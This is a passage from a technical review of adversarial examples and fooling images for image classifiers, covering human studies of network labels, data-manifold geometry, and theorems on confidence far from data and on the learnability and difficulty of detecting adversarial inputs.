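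With 48 labels to choose from, people agreed with AlexNet on about one image in ten, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on as many as half the images. A few images raised the average, including one labelled "chain-link fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. For at least three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often differed from AlexNet's.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels that did not fit an image's colours or shapes. They tested ten of the pattern images, with four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, mean agreement with the network was 49.8%. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the image, agreement dropped to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, the options for a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" also included "lighter", "missile"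 and "table lamp". All of these labels were available to the network too, yet it assigned over 99% confidence to its answer.

A simple correction for guessing shows how much the options matter. Suppose people know the network's label for a share s of the images and guess evenly among n labels for the rest. Mean agreement is then

s + (1 − s)/n

Solving for s gives 48% with two labels, 33% with four labels when the wrong ones are random, 5% with four when the wrong ones are well chosen, and 8% with 48 labels. If people recognised a fixed set of objects in the images, s would hardly depend on the wrong labels. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from ruling out poor labels, although the experiments with four labels used only ten of the 48 images.

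People's agreement with the network also varies between images of the same class. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five evolved images looked most and least like a given object, such as a penguin. Other people then agreed with the network well above chance on the "most like" images and below chance on the "least like" ones, although the network was equally confident about both sets.

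Static made with gradients gave the clearest negative result. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and changed them step by step until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was over 99% confident. People asked to pick the right one of three such images performed at chance, and they did not do significantly better on any single image. Zhou and Firestone used static made by an evolutionary algorithm, and they noticed that some of it contains a small, often central, object if you look closely. So whether people can find anything in static seems to depend on how it was made.

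Dujmović and colleagues tested whether images that fool many networks contain features that people use too. From 10,000 evolved images, they kept 20 that at least nine out of ten networks labelled alike. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, but less often than chance when they were well chosen. However, one of the researchers had first removed any image that looked like its class, which made disagreement more likely.

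### What "unrecognisable" means

Firestone reviewed the article by Dujmović and colleagues for *eLife*, which published the reviews and responses with it. Firestone argued that the original study had set out only to refute the phrase "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and that the recalculated averages also refute it, since all of them are above chance. By the same reasoning, a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight is not totally ineffective, however little they lose. Nguyen had conceded in a message to Firestone that the phrase "might have been an overstatement". Firestone also objected that the researchers had chosen the harder labels by picking wrong answers that looked right to them, so it was no surprise that these answers looked right to other people.

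Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that unrecognisable images can be made, not that all of their images were unrecognisable. They also said that Zhou and Firestone had done much more than refute a phrase. Zhou and Firestone describe "surprisingly universal agreement" and write that people can appreciate "deeper features" in the images.

The data are mostly undisputed. Firestone accepted that people performed at chance on the static made with gradients, but thought the limits of human eyesight might explain this. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason, because the same algorithm produced some pattern images that people could match with their labels and others they could not. Firestone accepted this argument for the patterns but not for the static.

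Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people had spontaneously recognised most of the images. They distinguished looking like a thing from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog, for example, without anyone taking it for one. A standard classifier's output cannot show this difference because the classifier has to choose one of its labels, and the same is true of people's answers in a forced-choice experiment.

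*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reports a pilot study using small CIFAR-10 photographs, altered as heavily as possible without changing the correct label a ResNet-18 gave them. Five people chose among the ten classes or answered "cannot tell". They were right on 85% of the unaltered photographs but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones, for which they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The network was right every time, with almost complete confidence. The 8% comes from only 12 judgements, and random noise of the same L2 size was just as damaging, so the size of the change, rather than its pattern, may explain the loss. A second network still labelled 48.5% of the most heavily altered images correctly, so networks are a poor substitute for people in such tests.

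### Small perturbations also shift people's choices

People plainly see the original object in an adversarial example, but they might also pick up some trace of the attacker's class. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this by showing 38 people photographs for about 70 milliseconds each and asking, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog. They made the perturbations against ten networks at once, after giving each network an extra layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, which is enough to notice. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph.

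*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for an experiment of this design, also with 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the control. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.66, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. With no time limit, people still confused cats and dogs more often with the adversarial perturbation (13.5% against 8.9%), so part of the effect may come from noise covering important details.

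Their later experiments avoided this problem by showing two altered versions of one photograph for as long as people liked. For example, one version of an omelette photograph was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People sometimes had to pick the more cat-like version and sometimes the more truck-like one, so always choosing the clearer picture would not help them. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, 389 people picked the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, a small effect (d = 0.18) but unlikely to be chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations picked that version 85.3% of the time. Even at 16 steps, people made few errors when naming the object in a single altered image.

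The effect on people also depends on the network used to make the perturbation. When Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a transformer and a convolutional network, people more often chose the transformer's version as closer to the target class (d = 0.91). The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph.

Some perturbations change what people see. *L-WISE* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which targeted changes made people see an object of a different class. Such an image is no longer an adversarial example in the usual sense, because people agree with the new label. The experiment used networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, but this training does not make a network classify as people do, as the title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states. Klein,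 Brendel and Wichmann (2026) found in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* that people and networks still differ in which images are hard for them.

### Judging an image by its content or its source

These results affect what a detector should reject. The evolved chain-link fence is OOD by source, because it did not come from a camera, but it is still a picture of a chain-link fence, and AlexNet labelled it correctly. In Li and colleagues' terms, the fence is a covariate shift, like a cartoon, whereas static in which people find nothing is a semantic shift. A detector based on content should accept the fence and reject the static, and one based on source should reject both. The retrained network that rejected most of the recognisable PicBreeder pictures was classifying them by source.

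A test set of evolved images usually includes some that people recognise and some that they don't. Counting every accepted image as a failure penalises a detector that judges content for accepting images that people also recognise. The conflict is even clearer with adversarial examples, because the perturbation barely affects people's choices, so a detector that judged content as people do would accept them.

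Detectors that compare features have a related problem. The evolved "baseball" has stitching, so it should share some features with real baseballs without the network being at fault. People find nothing in gradient-made static, however, that matches the label. If its features in the network's late layers still resemble those of real photographs, as they do for many of the noise-like images that Feather and colleagues made, the network is relying on something that people do not see or do not use.

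## Measurements of distance from the training data

Static is much further from real photographs than adversarial examples are, and for small images a short calculation shows by how much. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Attackers commonly limit themselves to changing each value by 8/255, about 0.031. Changing all of them by that amount moves the image an L2 distance of

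√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

Now suppose someone fills an image with uniform noise, so that each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Where a fixed image has the value a, the expected squared difference is

1/12 + (a − 1/2)²

The first term is the variance of the noise, and the second is zero only if a is halfway between black and white. The two terms sum to at least 256 over 3,072 values, so the root-mean-square distance between the noise and any fixed image is at least 16, about nine times the length of the perturbation. For an image whose values are all 0 or 1, the distance is 32.

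Adversarial perturbations are usually much smaller than the distance between real images of different classes. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) measured the L2 distance from each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to the nearest photograph of a different class, and the distances ranged from 3.61 to 18.57. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) used the L∞ norm and found no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes closer than 0.212, which is almost seven times the usual limit on a perturbation in that norm.

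On MNIST, an adversarial change can be larger than the distance between some digits of different classes. Goodfellow and colleagues changed each of a digit's 784 pixel values by 0.25, which leaves the digit readable but can move the image an L2 distance of 7. Risse and colleagues found digits of different classes only 3.03 apart.

The most isolated CIFAR-10 photograph is 18.57 from its nearest neighbour in another class, which is more than the minimum of 16 for noise. It may have a closer neighbour in its own class, but a threshold on nearest-neighbour distance is not guaranteed to separate even noise from photographs.

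Many fooling images are also much smoother than static. If a photograph's values typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, it is about 21 from uniform noise but only 14 from a flat grey square. Two such photographs whose deviations from grey are unrelated are about 20 apart, so each is closer to the flat square than to the other. A flat image with a few altered pixels, like those of Kumano and colleagues, can fool a classifier without being far from the data in pixel space.

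### How adversarial examples leave the manifold

Measuring an image's distance to the data manifold requires knowing where the manifold lies. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a data set, FONTS, whose manifold they knew. A program generates the images by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, and the manifold consists of every image the program can produce. To measure an altered image's distance to the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the shift, scale, shear and rotation that produced the image closest to the altered one.

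No such program exists for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, so they treated the flat space through the original image's 50 nearest neighbours as the manifold and found the closest point in it by least squares.

They attacked the classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back within the allowed size after each one. On FONTS, the closest point on the manifold was almost always the original image. If x is that image, δ the perturbation and π(x + δ) the closest point, then

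‖(x + δ) − π(x + δ)‖ ≈ ‖δ‖

The distance to the manifold is about equal to the size of the perturbation, so the perturbation must leave the manifold almost at right angles. Any large component along the manifold would move the closest point on it away from x. The EMNIST results were similar, despite the cruder approximation.

The EMNIST measurement shows that adversarial examples leave the manifold nearly perpendicularly, but random noise would leave it at almost the same angle. The 50 neighbours span at most 50 of the 784 dimensions of pixel space, so a random perturbation would on average have only 6.4% of its squared length within that span. About 97% of its length would count as distance from the manifold.

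Stutz and colleagues also produced adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, or close to it. For each class, they trained a generative network with an encoder that turns an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels. Because each network has learned only one class, the new image should keep its correct label. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover.

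These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also became rarer as the classifiers trained on more images, falling along with the ordinary test error, while attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on new, unaltered images. An outlier detector would have no basis for rejecting them. However, the generative networks were imperfect, and some of their images, including a misshapen A, were probably not on the true manifold. The faces they generated were often unrealistic.

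### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation of why adversarial examples leave the data manifold perpendicularly. The manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet with images of cats and guacamole scattered over it. Shamir and colleagues propose that the decision boundary between the two classes is a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, with shallow dimples that take it just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than a set of vertical walls that divide the first sheet into cat and guacamole areas.

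In this account, training first pulls the boundary towards the manifold (the "clinging" phase) and then bends it around the training images (the "dimpling" phase). No training image lies above or below the manifold, so the network's output can change steeply in those directions, which makes shallow dimples enough to separate the classes. An attacker then only has to move a cat image a short way down through the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because its direction is unrelated to what guacamole looks like.

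Shamir and colleagues watched this process directly in two and three dimensions by training small networks on points along a line in a plane and on points across a sheet in a cube. Both decision boundaries first moved close to the data and then bent around the points, and the gradients at the data were almost perpendicular to the line or sheet. Two of the three directions in the cube run along the sheet, so a random direction would usually not be close to perpendicular, and the gradients' alignment in this case must come from training.

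For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. With a code of 128 numbers, the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images form a 128-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. They split each perturbation into a part along this surface and a part perpendicular to it, and also ran attacks restricted to one direction or the other. Attacks restricted to the surface had to move images about four to six times as far as unrestricted attacks, while attacks perpendicular to it had to move them at most 3% further than unrestricted attacks.

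These results fit the model, but the proportion of pixel directions that run along the manifold is enough to explain most of them. If a classifier is equally sensitive in all n pixel directions, and k of them run along the manifold, the part of a perturbation along the manifold should produce k/n of the change in the logits. An attack confined to the manifold should need to move √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one. The table compares these predictions with the measurements.

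| Data | Effect along the manifold, predicted | Measured | Extra distance along the manifold, predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 8% | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 4% | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 2% | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, equal sensitivity predicts the measurements fairly well. On MNIST, the network was more sensitive along the manifold than equal sensitivity predicts, which is the opposite of what the model suggests. Shamir and colleagues themselves compared the perturbations' directions with random ones, and found the perturbations more perpendicular to the manifold only on CIFAR-10. They suggest that MNIST is different because a linear classifier can handle it. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) found a similar misalignment between classifiers' gradients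 and the manifold, with the same caution that even random vectors have some component along it.

The autoencoder is also too inaccurate to measure how far an image is from the manifold. CIFAR-10 photographs were an average distance of 7.88 from their reconstructions, whereas the perturbations that changed their labels averaged about 0.3 in length. (The reported mean squared error of 0.0001 would imply a distance of only 0.55, which is still longer than the perturbations.) Shamir and colleagues can therefore compare directions near a photograph, but they cannot show that the photograph is on the manifold and its adversarial version is not.

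They also tracked the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary while a network trained. The distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. But it was already small before training began, so this result supports the model less strongly than the low-dimensional pictures do.

### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so even a perfect test for leaving it would miss them. In the clearest example, which uses artificial data, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3 (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first presented as *Adversarial Spheres*). The spheres are the manifold. After each gradient step, the attack rescales the point to its original length, so it stays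 on its sphere.

A network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but the attack found mistakes on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on the sphere must be close to most points, however good the classifier is, unless it makes almost none. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

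Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The errors are furthest from other points on average when they all sit together in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap containing 1% of the sphere therefore starts at a height of just 0.10, close to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises the bound only from 0.10 to 0.23.

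An outlier detector cannot help here, because the misclassified points are as normal as any others. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that nothing about such a point could reveal tampering. A detector also cannot safely rely on the nearest training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that a point on the outer sphere is generally closer to points on the inner sphere than to others on its own. With these radii, the typical distance is about 1.64 to a point on the inner sphere and 1.84 to another point on the outer sphere.

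It is uncertain how much of this applies to photographs. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but is 6.59 from the average digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits, unlike that of the sphere, therefore leaves room for much more robust classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the bound with the caution that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere.

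The sphere is also an unusual manifold, since 499 of the 500 directions at any point run along it and only one leads off it. If photographs occupy a region with far fewer dimensions, most of the directions in which an attacker can change an image lead off that region.

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues tested real images using two approximations of the manifold. The first is a generative network, whose latent code they attacked much as Stutz and colleagues had. They write that such attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones, but for normally trained classifiers their PGD results support this only on CIFAR-10, where the latent attack reduced accuracy to 3.4% and the pixel attack to 5.4%. On MNIST the pixel attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.9% against 10.7% for the latent attack, and on ImageNet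 both reduced it to almost zero. The latent attack can also change the picture a great deal, so many of the images it produces may not be adversarial examples in the usual sense of images with a small perturbation.

Their second approximation avoids this problem. They found the directions in which CIFAR-10 images of a class vary most and least, and limited the size of the attack in both cases. Restricting the attack to the 500 most variable directions reduced accuracy to 12%, while restricting it to the 500 least variable ones reduced accuracy to 22%. Both attacks used the same number of directions, so that number cannot explain the difference. The result goes against the idea that networks are most sensitive off the manifold. However, a flat space of 500 dimensions includes many images that are not natural photographs, so a perturbation inside it may leave the true, curved manifold.

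In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) knew exactly the manifold their data came from. Their program draws a curve from a list of latent numbers, and the classifier decides whether the curve crosses itself. The program can also compute the correct answer for any curve, so they could check whether an attack had changed the true label. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million 60-by-60-pixel images, and it reached 98.75% accuracy.

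The most effective of nine sizes of latent attack reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. Changing the pixels by an L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced it to 12.86%. The latent attack tended to cause errors on curves that people also find difficult, such as near-crossings, whereas the pixel attack worked on easy curves too. With a thin manifold and plenty of data, almost all the blatant errors were off the manifold.

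Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on images with added Gaussian noise, which in effect thickens the manifold. Its accuracy under the same pixel attack was 92.84%. They take this as further evidence that leaving the manifold caused the errors, although noise might also help by making the network's output smoother. Accuracy fell to 88.52% on images twice as wide and high, with a perturbation of 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same. They expect the method to need more data as images grow, and it was much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

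### Off the manifold but close to it

A manifold has no thickness, so an image can be off it and still be arbitrarily close to it. Stutz and colleagues say that ordinary adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution. This is correct for an ideal manifold, but it does not mean that the examples are far from it, since a photograph with one pixel value rounded differently would also have zero probability.

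Real photographs don't lie exactly on an ideal manifold either. Kindermans and Staats note that lenses and compression leave traces in images, which makes it very hard to decide whether a natural image is on the manifold. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of an image's 3,072 values would move the image an L2 distance of about 0.55, which is further than the average of 0.3 that Shamir and colleagues needed to change a CIFAR-10 label. A detector that uses only the distance to the manifold would have to reject the noisy photograph before the adversarial one. To separate them, a detector needs to recognise the direction of the perturbation or its effect on the network. *GeoDetect* (2026), for example, looks for departures from the manifold of clean images in the feature space of models such as CLIP.

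Being off the manifold is also different from being OOD. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) describes a manifold of all natural images, on which each data set occupies its own region. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, photographs from another collection are on this manifold but out of distribution. A small perturbation moves a CIFAR-10 image slightly off the manifold, and larger ones move it further until only noise is left. In this account, adversarial examples and static are both off the manifold, but static is much further from it.

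The question of whether a single image came from the training distribution has no definite answer. A distribution describes how often a process produces different results, and two processes with different distributions can produce the same result. If someone rolls a six, you cannot tell from that roll whether the die was fair. Classifiers make far more errors on a large batch of adversarial examples than on a batch of photographs, so the two batches clearly have different distributions, but this does not show whether any one image came from the training distribution. For this reason, Kindermans and Staats asked whether images were on the manifold. Detectors that estimate the probability of an image instead test whether a model assigns the image a low enough value to reject it.

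The table lists what each distance measure shows about the two kinds of image. The pixel figures are for 32 by 32 colour images with the usual limit of 8/255.

| Measure | Adversarial example | Fooling image |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance in pixels | At most 1.74 from the original | At least 16 from any fixed image for uniform noise; no direct measurement for evolved or gradient-made images |
| L∞ distance in pixels | At most 0.031 from the original | No direct measurement |
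| Distance to the data manifold | About the size of the perturbation for letters and digits; no direct measurement for photographs | No direct measurement |
| Distance in features | Varies; small if the attacker copies another image's features | Varies; small at late layers if the image is made to match a photograph |

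## What can be proved far from the data and close to it

Uniform noise lies at least nine times as far from a CIFAR-10 photograph as an adversarial example usually does, and researchers have proved different results for the two distances. A large family of networks must eventually become confident as inputs move farther from the data. Close to the data, building a detector that withstands every small perturbation is about as hard as building a classifier that does, unless unlimited computing time makes such a classifier easier to build.

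### Why confidence rises far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the first result for networks built with ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so the whole chain of layers reduces to

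f(x) = Vx + a

Here f(x) is the list of logits and V has one row of weights for each class. Inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a convex region with flat sides. N units allow at most 2ᴺ patterns, so there are finitely many regions. Convolutions, residual connections and average or max pooling preserve this structure.

The theorem requires that no region's V have two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there are a factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network gives αx a confidence of at least 1 − ε in class k. As α grows, the confidence tends to 1. The points αx form a ray that starts at the all-black image and runs through x.

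The proof first shows that the ray ends up in a single region. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so the ray must reach one that it never leaves. In this last region, the logit of class i is

α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ

where vᵢ is row i of V. This is a straight line in α with slope vᵢ · x. The class with the steepest slope eventually takes the lead, and its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to α. Its confidence is

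1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gapᵢ))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every gap grows without limit, so the sum shrinks to zero.

Suppose two classes have logits 3α + 2 and 2α + 2 in the last region, so the gap between them is α. The confidence is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. With more classes, the confidence approaches 100% only slightly later. If 999 other classes all trail by the same gap, the confidence is 95.7% at a gap of 10 and 99.996% at a gap of 17.

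The conditions exclude ties between classes. If two classes had identical rows, the gap between their scores would stay the same however far the input moved along a ray. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which different rows share the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and a region with identical rows would affect only the rays that end in it.

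A detector that rejects low-confidence inputs therefore fails on inputs far enough from the data. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T before softmax, only increases the required distance by a factor of about T. A detector could instead reject logit gaps larger than any that real images produce, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But the gap changes continuously along the ray, so if it starts small, it passes through the values typical of real images as it grows.

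Not every classifier behaves like this. The radial basis function networks that resisted Goodfellow and colleagues' noise become unsure far from the data, and Hein and colleagues calculated how far is enough. If there are K classes and r is the distance to the nearest training image, every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

The constant γ sets how quickly each unit's response fades with distance, and A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once r exceeds 2.64. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of finding neural networks with a similar guarantee.

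### What bounded pixel values leave open

Pixel values are bounded, so a ray eventually leaves the set of valid images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than √3,072, or about 55, apart in L2 distance, and a network's region of guaranteed confidence might begin further out than that. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

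They tested how much it matters by multiplying images of uniform noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. Most of the results were not valid images, so they also moved every value above the maximum back to the maximum. The table gives their results for four normally trained networks. (SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

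| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Images above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to their maximum, so the result is a mostly white image with darker specks. The construction in the proof therefore yields valid fooling images on the four networks measured, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Ordinary noise does not always produce high confidence. On smoothed noise inside the valid range, average confidence was only 46% for the MNIST network and 83% for the CIFAR-10 network. Training a network to give low confidence on noise can also raise the factor needed for high confidence, and on MNIST it raised the median factor to 3 × 10¹⁵.

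The theorem only partly explains fooling images. It guarantees high confidence in some class, but Nguyen and colleagues produced images for classes they had chosen. It also doesn't cover transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, although static also fooled ViT-B/16, which is a transformer.

### Learning to reject outliers without seeing any

Since confidence can fail far from the data, a detector might learn from the training images which inputs are normal and reject everything else. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when an algorithm that sees only normal data can do this. It considers a collection of cases, each pairing a distribution of normal inputs with a distribution of outliers. OOD detection is learnable for the collection if, as the training set grows, one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that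 its family of classifiers allows, at a single rate for all the cases.

If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial family of classifiers, because normal inputs and outliers can overlap. Suppose one picture makes up 10% of normal inputs and 30% of outliers, and the detector classifies everything else correctly. If a tenth of all inputs are outliers, accepting the picture causes errors on 3% of inputs and rejecting it causes errors on 9%. If half of all inputs are outliers, accepting it causes errors on 15% and rejecting it on 5%, so rejecting it is better. The right choice depends on how common outliers are, which can't be determined from normal training data.

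Fang and colleagues proved that, for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, detection can remain unlearnable even if no input can be both normal and an outlier. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. Ordinary networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make classification learnable. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this is little help in practice because there are 256 to the power of 3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images, a number with about 7,400 digits.

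In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though it does not depend on how common outliers are. They also identified favourable cases, and concluded that detection is learnable for images when outliers clearly differ from normal images in both content and style. They advised against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

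Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, made the contrast between near and far outliers more precise. They first disproved a conjecture from the 2022 work that a finite VC dimension is enough whenever the family contains a perfect detector. Their counterexample uses detectors that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Any finite sample of normal numbers is compatible with infinitely many choices of the missing number, so an algorithm can avoid accepting the outlier only by rejecting many normal inputs too. This holds even if the algorithm can take as many samples as each case requires.

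The problem becomes solvable if every outlier is more than a known distance τ from every normal input. The detector draws a ball of radius τ around each training image and accepts only inputs inside a ball. It never accepts an outlier, and it rejects fewer normal inputs as the training set grows. For data of limited extent, including all images with a fixed range of pixel values, Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that a single sample size works for every case.

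Static nearly satisfies this condition, because uniform noise has only a negligible chance of producing a photograph. Adversarial examples don't satisfy it in a useful way. An adversarial example lies within a small distance ε of a real image, so τ has to be smaller than ε. The detector would then need a training image within τ of almost every future photograph, but ordinary photographs lie much further apart.

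Garov and Chaudhuri found that nearby outliers also become learnable if we assume that the density of outliers (or of normal inputs) changes gradually from place to place. Under this assumption, if outliers and normal inputs don't overlap, few outliers can lie right next to normal data. The assumption may be reasonable for accidental outliers, but an attacker deliberately puts inputs right next to normal data.

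All of these impossibility results concern an algorithm that must handle every case in a broad collection, so they don't show that a detector will fail on a particular set of outliers. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because the usual test sets have favourable properties such as separation.

### Detecting adversarial examples and classifying them

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, if computing time is unlimited, a classifier that may refuse altered images can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as one that must label every image. Many researchers had assumed that detecting an altered image is easier than labelling it correctly, because a detector can refuse to answer.

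In this setting, a detector is a classifier with one extra output, "reject". The proof uses three error rates, all of them averages over natural images x with correct label y:

- The risk is the share of natural images that the system does not label correctly. Rejecting a natural image counts as an error.
- The robust risk of a classifier at distance ε is the share of natural images for which at least one input within ε gets a wrong label.
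- The robust risk with detection at distance ε is the share of natural images for which the detector either fails on x itself or accepts an input within ε and gives it a wrong label.

In the theorem, Tramèr takes a detector with risk a and robust risk with detection b at distance ε, and constructs from it a classifier with risk at most a and robust risk at most b at distance ε/2. The construction works for any distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality.

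The classifier runs the detector on its input x̂ and, if the detector accepts x̂, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If there is none, the classifier guesses.

Now take a natural image x on which the detector is robust, and let x̂ be within ε/2 of it. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts x itself and x is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find some other input x′ instead. By the triangle inequality,

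d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′ and correctly labels every input it accepts within ε of x, so the label of x′ is also correct. The classifier therefore correctly labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because turning one valid word into the other takes three flips. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearest valid word.

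Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects x̂ if any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to x̂. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so a robust classifier labels it correctly. If x̂ has a wrong label, its label differs from the halfway point's, and the detector rejects it. The proof requires such halfway points to exist, as they do for the L2 and L∞ distances. The detector labels an unaltered image correctly only if the classifier is robust on it, so its accuracy on these images drops to the classifier's robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust risk.

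The first theorem extends to detectors any limit that holds for every classifier, however slow. If no classifier can be robust at distance ε, no detector can be robust at 2ε. (Tramèr gives the detector's distance as ε/2, which appears to be a slip.) The theorem doesn't extend limits that depend on computing time.

### Checking what detectors claim

The search in these constructions is far too slow for practical use because it has to find particular points in a ball with thousands of dimensions. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. If they imply a slow classifier far more robust than any known one, either the detector's designers have made a breakthrough in robust classification without announcing it or the results are wrong.

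This test assumes that unlimited computing time would not make robust classification easy. If it did, a strong detector would be no surprise. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but they make errors on new ones. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector. However, the argument is not a proof, and computer scientists have constructed artificial problems in which extra computing time does help.

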